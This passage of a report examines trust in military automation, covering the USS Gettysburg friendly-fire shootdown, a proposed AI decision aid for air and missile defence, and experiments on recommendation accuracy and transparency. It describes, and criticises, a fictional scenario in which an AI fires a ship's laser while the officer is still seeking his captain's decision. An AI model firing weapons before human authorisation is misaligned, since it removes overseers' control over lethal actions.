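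Gettysburg fired the first missile at about 11.25 p.m. Greenwich time. It hit a tanker jet that had just refuelled another jet. The two men in the tanker thought the missile was chasing a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected and survived. About a minute later, the crew of the second jet saw another missile coming and lit the afterburners. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The cruiser had also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

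Meanwhile, the strike group's lawyer noticed blue tracks, the usual colour for friendly forces, where the group had identified a cruise missile. At least one display in the strike group was therefore showing a friendly aircraft at about the time Gettysburg was firing on what had been identified as a missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The group's battle watch captain, who supervised the fight for the admiral, did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

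### What a missing reply is worth

Four sources could have helped the cruiser's crew recognise the jets, and all four had problems.

| Source | What it normally provides | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | An encrypted reply from a friendly aircraft | Intermittent faults over the deployment, and a malfunction that night |
| Link 16, a military data network | Each friendly aircraft's own report of its position and identity | Repeated losses over several weeks, including about three hours that evening |
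| The ship's main radar | A continuous track of each aircraft | Reduced coverage until shortly before the shots |
| The E-2D's radar | A wider view from above | A fault in the radar |

The War Zone quotes the investigators' list of IFF faults, which includes out-of-date replies, encrypted replies that did not appear on the screen, and replies that the system did not match with the tracks on another network, which pools radar data from several ships. If the software does not match a reply to a track, the aircraft can remain "unknown" even though it has answered, and the operator then sees the same symbol as for an aircraft that has not answered.

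Early in the deployment, the Navy had also found "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system, according to a Business Insider report republished by Ubirata Online. The problems affected identification, tracking and weapons coordination. Several crew members told investigators that IFF had failed frequently. But nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command, and the people on watch when the ship fired did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. They had an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, according to the investigation report, quoted by Air Force Times.

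Suppose that 180 friendly jets and 20 missiles approach a ship, and that missiles never answer an IFF query. The probability that a contact showing no reply is a missile then depends on how many of the jets' replies reach the screen.

| Share of jets' replies that reach the screen | Jets with no reply shown | Missiles | Chance that a contact with no reply is a missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9 | 20 | 69% |
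| 30% | 126 | 20 | 14% |
| 0% | 180 | 20 | 10% |

A missing IFF reply is a serious warning when the system is working well, but gives the crew no new information when the system is out of action. Yet the label on the screen may be "unknown" in both cases.

A second source can make the error worse. If IFF and Link 16 each miss one jet in 20, independently of each other, a contact that appears on neither has a 98% chance of being a missile. If both have failed, the chance is still 10%. A crew that wrongly believes both are working will treat the two missing signals as separate evidence of a missile, although neither is evidence.

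Investigators blamed people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). In Lee and See's terms, the crew's trust had poor resolution, because it did not fall when the equipment got worse. Too much faith in machines does not fully explain this, since a watchstander with no information about the faults had little reason to trust IFF less that night than on any other.

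### An unconfirmed account from inside the fleet

Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote it in early 2025, months before the Navy released its report, and relied on unnamed sources. The Navy has since acknowledged software problems with IFF, but his claims about individual operators remain unconfirmed.

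Eyer says that at least one operator on Gettysburg received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landed. The crew then reduced the radar coverage and lost track of the aircraft. When the radar detected it again, someone identified it as an incoming missile. If this is right, the crew had evidence that the jet was friendly but lost it when the track was interrupted.

Eyer says a second operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the ship's computer. He attributes this to software faults that could hold up three kinds of message: IFF replies, reports of radar emissions, and the position reports that friendly aircraft send over Link 16. He says the Navy had delivered the software without telling the crew about these faults. An operator who reports by pressing a button needs to see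 whether the report has arrived, just as an email program shows that a message is still in the outbox.

Eyer also describes a safeguard that automatically queries a target before any missile launch and blocks the launch if the target gives a valid reply. If a friendly aircraft's reply can't get through, the safeguard permits the launch, just as it would against a real missile. A stricter design could permit a launch without a reply only if the ship had recently received replies from aircraft it knew to be friendly. The crew would need a way to override this restriction, because a ship with broken IFF must still be able to defend itself.

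### Showing whether a source is working

A useful test of a source's health has to follow its data all the way to the symbol on the screen. The simplest display would be a row of status lights, green for working and red for failed. If the lights checked only the equipment, some of the faults on Gettysburg might have left the IFF light green, because a receiver can pick up replies while the software fails to attach them to tracks.

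Ships could run such a test continuously, because they usually know where some friendly aircraft are. A ship's own helicopter, the early-warning aircraft and the jets circling the carrier should all show up as friendly. If twelve such aircraft are in range and only four have a current IFF reply, the display could show "4 of 12 known friendly aircraft answering". That reply rate is close to the middle row of the table above, where a missing reply means little. The list of known aircraft would have to come from a source other than IFF, such as the carrier's flight schedule, and the count would be unreliable with only one or two aircraft in range.

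The warning would also need to appear where operators are already looking. Like the integrated symbol in the infantry experiments, a ship's display could show identity and reliability together, replacing "unknown" with "no IFF reply, 4 of 12 answering". It could distinguish an aircraft that did not reply from one the ship could not query. For a contact that appears just after a gap in radar coverage, it could show when coverage returned. Otherwise, a jet that the radar has found again may look like a low-flying missile that has just come over the horizon.

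The display would have to keep showing each fault until somebody confirmed the repair, so that a new watch would see it when it took over. This feature is the most clearly relevant to Gettysburg, where the watch had just changed.

A warning that IFF is down has drawbacks. IFF on Gettysburg failed so often that the warning might have been lit for much of the deployment, and crews stop noticing a warning that is always there. The monitoring software can also fail, and a false report that everything is working would make the crew trust a faulty system more. A captain who knows that IFF is down still does not know what the contact is. The next step would be to radio the carrier and ask whether any of its jets are still out, but if the contact were a missile, there might not be time for an answer.

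### Crew, captain and strike group

The investigation gives some support to displaying sensor health. It lists the condition of IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances of the captain's decision, so The Aviationist's statement that no mechanical failures contributed is misleading, at least if "mechanical" includes electronics and software. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the state of the equipment and the group's proficiency. He thought an accurate assessment would have led to more questioning. A display of faults could have prompted the same questions on the ship.

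But some of the crew already knew about the faults, and a careful handover between watches could have passed on that knowledge without new software. The investigators also concluded that watchstanders across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). According to the report, as quoted in The Washington Times (2025), "multiple data points" should have shown the jets to be friendly.

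A health display would also not have corrected another false belief, that all friendly aircraft had landed. Suppose the crew thinks nine out of ten remaining contacts are missiles because the jets are back. If it then learns that IFF is dead, it should ignore the missing reply, but it will still put the chance of a missile at 90%. To correct that estimate, it needs to know how many aircraft are still in the air. The carrier's count of jets launched and landed might have done more to prevent the first shot than any warning about IFF. The two would work best together, because the count would give the crew a reason to expect friendly contacts and the warning would explain why they looked unknown.

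The investigators put most of the blame on the captain. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available. They also said he had low situational awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was happening around the ship, and that his team could not help him regain it. In judging him, they took into account earlier decisions beyond his control. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. The Washington Times says this followed a standard two-year tour, and that the redacted report does not say whether the Navy had fired him for cause.

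"Forceful backup" is the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake, and persisting until they respond. Both the investigation and Eyer's account suggest it was missing. Eyer says that someone on the carrier announced over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it. A junior watchstander might find it easier to challenge a captain if the screen showed that IFF was unreliable, but people would still have to be willing to speak, and their commanders would still have to listen.

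The investigators found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the shot at the second jet. In a strike group, subordinate commanders can act on their own judgement while the admiral and his staff watch and step in if necessary. Hesitating in effect allows the next shot, as it does in supervisory control of an automatic weapon. The staff had about a minute between the two missiles to notice the first mistake, understand it and order a ceasefire. Even then, the order might have reached Gettysburg too late to keep the second jet's crew out of danger.

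More joint practice might have made such an order quicker. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut the group's planned ten-day exercise to two days. One official told investigators, "We never got the chance to say 'that does not work'". Longer exercises could also have exposed the equipment faults. If Truman's jets had repeatedly appeared as "unknown" on Gettysburg's screens in training, the crew would have had reason to doubt that label in combat.

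Navy officials told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on software repairs to correct deficiencies in Aegis, and had started 15 training initiatives. They did not mention a new display of sensor health. The IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, so other crews may also have been giving too much weight to missing replies. Repairs should make that mistake less common, but they will not remove every gap in the air picture. A cruiser may have to reduce its radar coverage whenever its helicopter lands, even with all its equipment working.

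## A proposed AI decision aid for air and missile defence

A display showing which sensors were faulty would help a captain judge how far to trust the air picture, but he would still have to predict what might happen if he fired, waited or queried the contact again. In 2020 and 2021, researchers and students at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, outlined an AI aid that would make such predictions for air-defence crews. They also asked what would lead operators to trust the aid, and what might go wrong if operators trusted it too little or too much. The aid consisted of diagrams and computer simulations, and no operators took part.

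### From data to predicted outcomes

Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) drew up the basic design of an "outcome-oriented decision aid" in their master's project, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*. They argued that the armed forces had concentrated on collecting and merging data, and that computers could now use the data to propose courses of action and predict their consequences.

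The design divides an engagement into 17 decisions, from collecting the first sensor data to authorising a second shot. Courses of action first appear about halfway through. The aid uses the target's track and the positions of friendly forces to calculate when and where a shot is possible. It requests each weapon's location and status over the network, compares the weapons' capabilities and readiness, and predicts how likely each is to succeed. It then ranks the targets and the possible attacks by weighing the value of each outcome against its probability. Once someone has chosen an attack, the aid fills in the order and sends it. If it predicts that the first shot will miss, it can start preparing a second before the first arrives.

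Jones and colleagues also wanted the aid to act as a fast war game, predicting how the enemy will respond and what that response will lead to. For example, it might warn that using a long-range interceptor on this missile would leave none for the next.

They modelled the flow of data but did not design a screen. They required that operators be able to trust and understand the aid's guidance, and noted that a learned algorithm often gives its answer without the details behind it. For the riskiest choices, the aid would present several courses of action and the operator would pick one.

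A predicted outcome falls between status information and a recommendation. "Launcher 2 has an 80% chance of a hit and would then be empty" describes what could happen without recommending an action. Such predictions might protect operators from bad advice, as plain status information did in Crocoll and Coury's experiment. But they are harder to check than status information such as altitude, because the event has not happened yet.

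The display would also have to make clear which outcome the aid was predicting. If four missiles are approaching and the ship fires one shot at each, with an 80% chance of success per shot, the chance of stopping all four is 41%, provided the shots succeed or fail independently. A captain who reads "80%" as the ship's chance of escaping a hit would be far too confident.

A list of options can also mislead an operator, as the ranked list did in the artillery experiment by Rovira and colleagues. If the aid leaves out "wait and query again", a hurried operator may not think of it. Jones and colleagues nonetheless rated the nomination of options as low risk and automated it fully, reasoning that the aid only nominated options and did not carry them out.

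### A missile with 9.7 minutes to impact

To decide how much the aid should do alone, Jones and colleagues used a scale by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens that runs from level 1, fully manual, to level 10, fully automatic. They estimated how likely the aid was to make a mistake at each of the 17 steps and how bad that mistake would be, and gave the riskier steps to people.

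| Level | What the aid does | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Offers options, and the operator decides | Check for friendly forces nearby, select the attack |
| 5 | Proposes an action and waits for approval | Set the target's priority, attack, authorise a second attack |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator | Classify the target, locate it, validate the detection, validate the target, assess the result |
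| 10 | Acts alone | Collect data, detect, flag an emerging target, request more data, update the track, nominate options, issue orders |

They then simulated an attack by a Chinese DF-21D ballistic missile, which an early-warning radar detects 9.7 minutes before impact. In their model, a step takes about 5 seconds at level 10 and about 52 seconds at level 7. A manual step takes 3.4 minutes, and they assumed that a level 3 step takes almost as long. The time falls linearly between levels 3 and 8, so a level 5 step takes roughly 2 minutes. These figures give the following approximate timeline.

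| Stage | Minutes since detection |
|---|---|
| The aid flags the missile and requests more data | 0.4 |
| It classifies and locates the missile and validates the detection | 2.1 |
| The operator finishes checking for friendly forces | 5.6 |
| The aid nominates ways to attack | 5.7 |
| The operator approves the target's priority | 7.7 |
| The missile hits | 9.7 |
| The operator would have selected an attack | 11.1 |

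In all 1,000 runs of the simulation, the missile arrived while the operator was still choosing. Jones and colleagues therefore raised the automation of six steps, including checking for friendly forces, selecting the attack and carrying it out. The defence then succeeded in all 1,000 runs, taking 8.1 minutes on average.

They describe this version as AI-assisted decision-making, but every step was now at level 6 or higher. At level 6 the computer carries out an action unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time. The crew had therefore moved from approving recommendations to supervisory control. The two steps that the students had rated riskiest, checking for friendly forces and selecting the attack, were among those that had to change.

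### Where the minutes came from

Jones and colleagues calculated these figures from the time a threat takes to arrive, without timing any operators. For the manual figure, they took an easy scenario in which a drone needs 58.65 minutes to arrive and divided that time by 17 steps, which gave 3.45 minutes for each decision. For the fully automatic aid, they divided the 1.51 minutes a hypersonic missile would take to arrive, also by 17, which gave about 5 seconds a step. The manual figure therefore assumes that people would take almost an hour because that much time was available.

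The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. If a trained crew needed 30 seconds for each step, it could complete all 17 without AI in 8.5 minutes, before the DF-21D arrived. The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 fired at most a minute after the warning.

Some of the project's other findings follow from the same division. The students found that AI had to save more than about 97% of the manual time to succeed against the hypersonic missile, but this is just arithmetic, since 1.51 minutes is 97% less than 58.65. They also found that the early "observe" steps had the greatest effect on the total time. This was inevitable because each step took equally long and 7 of the 17 were "observe" steps.

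The simulation also assumed that the sensors detected every threat and that every shot hit. It involved one enemy missile at a time and no misidentified aircraft. It contained no mistakes for a person to catch, so removing the person could only save time. The simulation does show that an approval step can use up time a crew does not have, but it gives no evidence that automating the check for friendly aircraft would be safe. Jones and colleagues recommended replacing their estimates with real timings.

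### What shapes an operator's trust

Peh, in *Strategy to Improve the Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*, took up the question of trust in the same kind of aid. Peh Ming Hui, a major in the Singapore Army, argues that trust depends on more than the operator and the machine, and sorts the influences on it into five categories that run "outside-in". Peh's diagram of the system suggests what they are:

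- the operational environment, such as weather, terrain and electromagnetic conditions
- the organisation, which seems to include military culture, competency and people's mental model of the aid
- the operator
- the aid
- the interaction between operator and aid

The outer categories fit the earlier cases well. Patriot crews in 2003 learned from their organisation to trust the system without question, and a better screen would not have changed what their trainers rewarded. Conditions outside the command post, such as jamming, can also change how much crews should trust the aid.

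Representation belongs mainly to the interaction category, but it affects others too. A display can correct a mistaken mental model by showing what a label means, which would have helped the watchstander on the carrier off Virginia. It can also inform operators about the environment by showing that jamming has reduced the number of IFF replies. It can do little about military culture, except perhaps by giving a junior operator evidence to challenge a superior.

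Peh proposes to improve three things: people's perception of the aid, the aid's trustworthiness, and the "team" dynamics between the two. Because the aim is calibrated trust, improving perception should mean making it more accurate, but an organisation that has paid for an aid may be tempted to make people like it. *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics* (Thompson, 2021), another thesis from the school, examined ways to influence trust in AI within military units. A commander's endorsement or a polished interface could raise trust in good and bad aids equally, which would make trust less calibrated. Showing crews the aid's record of successes and mistakes would raise their trust only if the record was good.

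### When the aid contradicts the procedure

Peh's list of threats includes missiles, fighters and three problems within the crew's command post: too little trust in the aid, too much trust in it, and recommendations that conflict with the operator's concept of operations and tactical procedures. The conflict is the hardest problem to resolve because the operator cannot tell from the disagreement alone which side is wrong.

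Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) analysed a similar case in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, under the heading "Warfighter Mistrust". A ballistic missile is approaching, and the crew follows its own concept of operations instead of the AI's recommendation. The paper lists four hazards: the crew may respond too slowly, choose an ineffective countermeasure, aim at the wrong object (for instance a decoy instead of the warhead), or intercept at the wrong place or time.

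All four are real dangers, but describing the case as mistrust assumes the AI is right. The crew may have a good reason to refuse, such as a friendly aircraft the aid has not accounted for. They may also trust the aid and still follow the procedure, because an officer who fails after breaking doctrine has much more to explain than one who fails after following it.

An aid's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often it is right when it contradicts the procedure. If the aid and the procedure are each right 90% of the time about whether to fire or hold fire, and err independently, they disagree in 18% of cases. The aid is right in half of those (90% × 10%) and the procedure in the other half (10% × 90%). If the aid's accuracy rises to 95%, it is right in 68% of the disagreements. To calibrate their trust, crews would need to know the aid's record in past disagreements as well as its overall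 accuracy.

Showing predicted outcomes could help more than either figure, because it can show what the disagreement is about. Suppose a ship has eight interceptors, each with a 70% chance of stopping a missile. Four missiles are approaching, and the crew will not have time to fire again if the interceptors miss. The procedure is to fire two interceptors at each missile. The aid recommends firing one at each, because it predicts that four more missiles will come later.

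| Missiles expected to get through | No second wave | Second wave of four |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure: two interceptors per missile | 0.36 | 4.36 |
| Aid: one interceptor per missile | 1.2 | 2.4 |

If the screen shows only "fire one at each", the advice looks like a mistake. The table shows that the choice depends on the chance of a second wave, and that the aid's plan lets fewer missiles through on average if that chance is above 30%. A captain may have information about that chance that the aid lacks, for example that an air strike has just destroyed the enemy's launchers. Displaying the table would serve the same purpose as the list of assumptions in the TADMUS evidence panel, and would add the same reading time.

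This approach suits disagreements about tactics, but not rules about who may authorise a shot or what a crew may lawfully attack. If the rules forbid firing without positive identification, a prediction that firing would probably work does not give the operator permission.

Cruz and colleagues propose two main remedies. Developers should set time standards for the AI's decisions, which would help if the standards left the crew enough time to question a recommendation. The armed forces should also update the concept of operations regularly, before and after deploying the aid. This makes sense when the aid has exposed an outdated procedure. But if every update brings the procedure closer to the aid's advice, both will eventually contain the same mistakes, and crews will lose an independent check on that advice.

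In another of their scenarios, two AI systems, one at theatre level and one at strategic level, give contradictory advice while an enemy attacks a forward base. The attack may succeed because nobody engages the threat in time. They recommend that all the services contribute to the programming before deployment, which might prevent some contradictions. The crew would still need a rule for the rest, such as which system has priority when only seconds remain.

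### Varying automation with time and risk

Johnson and colleagues list four ways operators can misuse such an aid: distrusting it, relying on it too much, ignoring it, or misunderstanding its recommendations and predictions. In their design, the system also monitors the operator for errors, inattention, fatigue and misuse. This monitoring could catch a tired operator's mistake, but it would put pressure on operators to agree if the software treated every rejected recommendation as an error.

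Johnson and colleagues propose varying the level of automation according to the time available and the acceptable risk. A person should decide when a contact is ten minutes away and friendly jets are nearby, but the machine should probably act when a missile is thirty seconds away over an empty sea. A missile thirty seconds away in a sky full of friendly jets requires both speed and caution. Because the proposal allows more automation when time is very short, time may override risk in practice, as it did in the DF-21D simulation.

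The available time is itself an estimate, and it depends on how the aid classifies the object. If the software misclassifies a returning jet as a missile, it will also calculate that the ship has only seconds to respond. A rule that increases automation when time is short would then remove the human check just when it is needed. In 2003, Patriot's false ballistic missile track triggered an automatic launch in much this way. Contacts that appear late pose a similar problem, because the sensors have had less time to gather evidence about them.

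The operator also has to know which mode is in force. Cruz and colleagues open their study with a fictional story in which a young officer on night watch sees the message "Inbound Missile", the name of an aircraft carrier with "95%" beside it, and the question "Engage Target?" He doubts the message and calls the captain. While they are talking, the AI fires the ship's laser because the missile has crossed a preset threshold.

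The story presents the AI as making up for human hesitation, but the interface is poor. The officer sees a question and does not seem to know that the ship will fire if he fails to answer it. The "95%" could be the chance that the object is a missile or the chance that it is heading for the carrier. A message such as "Laser fires in 20 seconds unless you stop it" would have made it clear that delay counted as consent. If the identification had been wrong, the laser would have fired while he was still trying to check it.

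Showing the operator a deadline might also be a better way to vary automation than switching the whole system between modes. If a missile is 90 seconds from impact and an interceptor must launch at least 40 seconds before impact, the operator has 50 seconds to decide. That is enough for a 30-second radio call, and the screen could show the remaining time shrinking, much as the TADMUS response manager did. Commanders would still have to decide in advance whether the system should fire or hold when the time runs out.

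*Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022) adds a safeguard called metacognition, in which the AI monitors its own uncertainty. When the situation is unfamiliar or the AI predicts that it will perform badly, it alerts the operators and returns to manual operation. This would give crews the warning that those on Patriot and Gettysburg lacked. But it can conflict with the proposal to automate more when time is short. If a new type of missile arrived at high speed, the safeguard would return control to the operators when that proposal would increase automation.

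### What tests with operators could settle

These proposals rest on published research, discussions with experts and systems analysis. Cruz and colleagues also drew on their own experience, as two of the five worked for the US Missile Defense Agency and one was a Marine officer. These methods are good at finding ways an aid might fail, but they cannot show how often crews would ignore good advice or follow bad advice, or whether a remedy would change that. The 2021 project planned to deliver models and safety requirements, and it recommended further research on explanation, usability and human factors.

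The claim about time is the easiest to test. Researchers could time trained crews on each of the 17 steps in a simulator. If most steps take seconds, the case for automating the check for friendly forces becomes much weaker.

A test of the outcome-oriented display could give crews the same advice with and without its predicted consequences, and make some of the predictions wrong. The display would be worth having if it led crews to reject more of the bad advice without rejecting more of the good. Experiments on recommended plans, covered in the next section, come closer to such a test. A similar trial could have the aid contradict the procedure, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. If crews followed the procedure equally often in both cases, the explanation on the screen would not be helping them tell when the aid was right.

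Researchers need to test variable automation in a simulation where some of the "missiles" are friendly aircraft that the software has misidentified. They could pause it and ask the crew what the system will do next. If many crews answered wrongly, the changes of mode would themselves be creating a danger. Peh's strategy would be harder to refute as a whole, because it ranges from doctrine and training to leadership and policy. If an armed force changed all of these together and trust became better calibrated, nobody could tell which change had worked.

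In March 2022 Johnson still described the aid as a "future concept", but she reported tests of algorithms that could form part of it. In a thesis by Daniel Edwards, a simulated ship used a laser against a swarm of drones. The ship won 66% of 161 simulated battles when it shot the closest drone first, and 89% of 112 when it shot the armed drone first. Edwards then trained three kinds of algorithm to predict whether each strategy would win, the kind of forecast an outcome-oriented aid needs.

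The algorithms predicted the result correctly in 77% to 86% of test battles for the closest-first strategy and in 79% to 97% for the armed-first strategy. If the test battles had the same mix of results as the full set, a program that always predicted a win for the armed-first strategy would have been right about 89% of the time, and one of the three algorithms did worse than that. With about 35 test battles for each strategy, a few lucky predictions could change the algorithms' ranking. These figures don't measure whether an officer would have believed the forecasts.

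The Canadian researchers Hou, Ho and Dunwoody (2021) developed a model of trust that guided the design of a related aid for weapon engagements. The aid checks whether a proposed strike complies with the law and the rules of engagement before a person decides. Military participants used it in a large international exercise, in which one operator controlled several uncrewed vehicles, and gave the designers their assessments. They were judging planned strikes, so their opinions are limited evidence about a crew with seconds to stop a missile.

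## Experiments with recommended courses of action

Hou and colleagues asked users for their opinions of an aid, which does not show whether those users would notice bad advice. Experiments with planted errors can show this, as they did for aircraft identification. Several of these experiments have tested whole plans instead of single labels. Participants judged plans for air strikes, rescue flights, a Mars landing and missions by uncrewed vehicles, but none defended a ship or a base. Most had more time than a missile crew would, and many learned straight after each decision whether it had been right.

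### Good and bad advice in an F-16 cockpit

The most realistic of these experiments looked at air defence from the attacker's side. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 28 people in an F-16 simulator. Half were military pilots, averaging about 1,600 flight hours, and half had little or no flying experience. Each participant directed four uncrewed combat aircraft from a tablet in the cockpit and was told to destroy enemy air-defence sites and leave decoys alone.

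A mission lasted up to 15 minutes and contained five tracks. The aid combined the aircraft's sensor data into a confidence score for each track, and participants had to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. They could open the readings from each aircraft to check the score. After each decision, they received a message with the track's true identity.

The researchers controlled which recommendations were good:

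| Mission | The five recommendations | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three bad, then two good | 40% |
| 2 | All good | 100% |
| 3 | Three good, then two bad | 60% |
| 4 | All bad | 0% |

The sequence given here for missions 3 and 4 comes from the paper's text and fits the results, although a table in the paper gives a different one. Participants flew the missions in four different orders. They could rate their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet at any time, and a reminder blinked after 45 seconds. The analysis gave more weight to ratings made soon after a message had revealed the truth about a track.

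Trust averaged 3.82 in missions 2 and 3 and 2.37 in missions 1 and 4. Participants also followed more recommendations and identified more tracks correctly in the missions that were good or began well.

Scielzo and Lin conclude that trust did not recover within a mission. Trust was not significantly higher in mission 1, which ended with two good recommendations, than in mission 4, where every recommendation was bad. Late errors also did little damage to trust, which was not significantly lower in mission 3 than in mission 2. But trust seemed to reset with each new mission. The researchers argue that early accuracy anchors trust, and they attribute the reset to how unpredictable the aid was overall.

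The data also fit a simpler account. Each mission began with the kind of advice, good or bad, that made up most of it, so participants may have been responding to the majority of the advice and not to its order. The comparison also used averages for whole missions. If trust in mission 1 had climbed after the fourth track, the low ratings from the first three would still have held the average down. Ratings from just before and just after the change would be a better test of recovery.

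The tablet ratings did not correlate significantly with how often people followed the advice or how accurately they identified tracks. Scores on a questionnaire given after each mission did correlate with both (r = 0.48 and 0.41). Good advice would raise trust, compliance and accuracy together, so these correlations do not show that trust improved performance.

The task is fairly similar to air defence, since participants had to decide from fused sensor data whether a track was worth a missile. But real crews would not get the quick feedback that participants did, so their trust could stay too high or too low for much longer than one mission.

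### First impressions and workload

An earlier experiment from the same group was better designed to test first impressions. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) asked 28 people, 11 of whom had served in the military, to use drones to find and supply the survivors of a simulated tornado in Houston. The computer suggested flight paths, and switched between good and poor suggestions every three minutes. Each 12-minute mission therefore had equal periods of good and poor advice, and only the order differed.

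When a mission began with poor advice, participants were more likely to reject good advice throughout it. However, the paper reports no significant differences between the four missions in trust ratings or in overall responses to the advice. The results are some evidence that early poor advice makes people reject good advice, but weaker evidence that it lowers their trust.

Participants read 81% of the sets of suggestions before responding. After reading them, they accepted 71% of the good paths and 26% of the poor ones. They could tell the two apart because the screen drew each path on the map, so they could see whether it went through smoke or left the search area. If the screen had shown only an instruction such as "send drone 3", they would have had nothing to check.

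The researchers also varied workload, giving participants either four drones, or eight drones and a larger area. Participants found 91% of the survivors with four drones and 83% with eight, but neither their trust nor their handling of the advice changed significantly. The harder missions may not have been demanding enough to reveal an effect. Participants rated them as only slightly more effortful, and Hartzler and colleagues think participants checked so many suggestions because they had time to. Similarly, Scielzo and Lin suspect that the extra task in the F-16 experiment, steering around hostile fishing boats, was too easy.

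When participants in the rescue task did not read a suggestion, they usually rejected it (96 times out of 119). If they were in doubt, they could safely do this because they could always fly the drone themselves. A crew with a missile thirty seconds away has no such safe option, so the rescue results are weak evidence of what a crew would do with advice it could not check.

### Working through a proposed plan

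A designer can make people examine a plan if they have time. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tried this with a task about landing a probe on Mars. They recruited 90 novices online for each of two phases and gave them no time limit.

In each of ten scenarios, participants saw a proposed trajectory and six charts for assessing it, including speed at each altitude, heating and acceleration. Shading on the charts marked the safe, risky and dangerous ranges. Some participants only looked at the charts, while others had to mark each one "good", "bad" or "maybe". Everyone then decided whether to land or abort, saw whether the AI agreed, and made a final decision. The "AI" was a script that was always right in the first phase and right 60% of the time in the second.

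The main measure was how often a participant's first decision matched the AI's, which the researchers treat as a rough sign of shared awareness of the situation. With the AI that was right 60% of the time, a participant who made no mistakes would match it in 60% of scenarios. Participants who marked the charts came closer to that figure than those who only looked, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). With the perfect AI, those who marked the charts had slightly poorer awareness and lower trust, but these differences were not significant either. Marking the charts made the task more demanding and frustrating in both phases.

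The measure is also loose. If the AI is right in six scenarios and wrong in four, someone who matches it in all four wrong cases and two of the right ones also scores 60%, with only two correct decisions out of ten.

The experiment showed more clearly that participants made better decisions when they knew the conditions for the landing. Some viewed the satellite positions, dust storms and angle of entry before seeing the trajectory. They matched the perfect AI in roughly 80% to 95% of scenarios, against 60% to 85% for people who had not seen the conditions. When the less reliable AI was wrong, people who knew the conditions were significantly less likely to follow it (p = 0.0006), although they still did so about 40% of the time. Their ratings of the AI's capability, a measure of trust, did not change significantly.

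This information helped so much because the AI failed in particular weather, the screens showed the weather, and the researchers had designed the errors so that novices could detect them. The equivalent in air defence would be to show a crew, before the aid recommends a shot, that few friendly aircraft are answering IFF. Background unrelated to the aid's weak points would mostly slow the crew down.

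The experiment cannot show whether experienced officers would gain less, because they already know much of what the novices learned from the screens, or more, because they would know what to do with it. A crew with one minute could not mark six charts, so the method looks better suited to plans that crews review before a raid, such as where to put launchers and how many interceptors to hold back.

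### What the aid proposes, why, and what it expects

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, presents a widely used model that designers can use to decide which information to put beside a plan. The model divides what an aid shows the operator about itself into three levels of transparency. The examples here apply those levels to air defence.

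| Level | What the operator learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the aid is doing or proposes to do | Engage track 12 with launcher 2 |
| 2 | Why, and within what constraints | Closing on the base, no IFF reply, launcher 1 reloading |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | 80% chance of a hit, launcher 2 then empty |

Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposal and its predicted outcome, without level 2. That seems like the wrong level to drop in air defence, because the weak point in labelling the Tornado hostile was the missing IFF reply, which is level 2 information.

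Chen and colleagues state explicitly that trust should fall if the extra information reveals that an aid is unreliable. The model therefore does not predict that transparency will raise trust, and by its standard a higher trust score is not in itself a success.

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested levels 2 and 3 on 142 students in Western Australia. In each of 120 simulated missions, the students had up to 60 seconds to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles. They had to weigh travel time, fuel and how easily an enemy could detect each vehicle, and adjust the figures for conditions such as traffic.

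One group worked from the map and the basic figures. A second group also saw the computer's final scores for each vehicle (roughly level 2). The third group saw all of this and how each condition had changed the scores (roughly level 3). Everyone completed half the missions with a recommendation and half without. The recommendation was right 82.5% of the time.

Students chose the right vehicle in 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without. Among those who had a recommendation, students who also saw the computer's scores reached 91%, significantly more than those who did not. Accepting every recommendation would have given 82.5%, so the students were catching many of the computer's errors. Without a recommendation, the scores made no significant difference. However, a direct test of whether the effect of the scores depended on having a recommendation was not significant (p = 0.28),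 so the results do not establish that explanatory information works only alongside advice.

From level 2 to level 3, average trust rose from 2.14 to 2.57 out of 5 and the time taken to make correct decisions fell from 19.9 to 15.7 seconds, but accuracy did not improve significantly. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the faster decisions to simple symbols that students could take in quickly. Four seconds would be useful in a command post, but students with no extra information were faster than either group, at 14.2 seconds.

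The findings apply best to weapon assignment, where an operator also compares resources against several criteria. They apply less well to deciding whether to fire, because in the students' task one of the two vehicles was always the better choice and a wrong choice put no lives at risk.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

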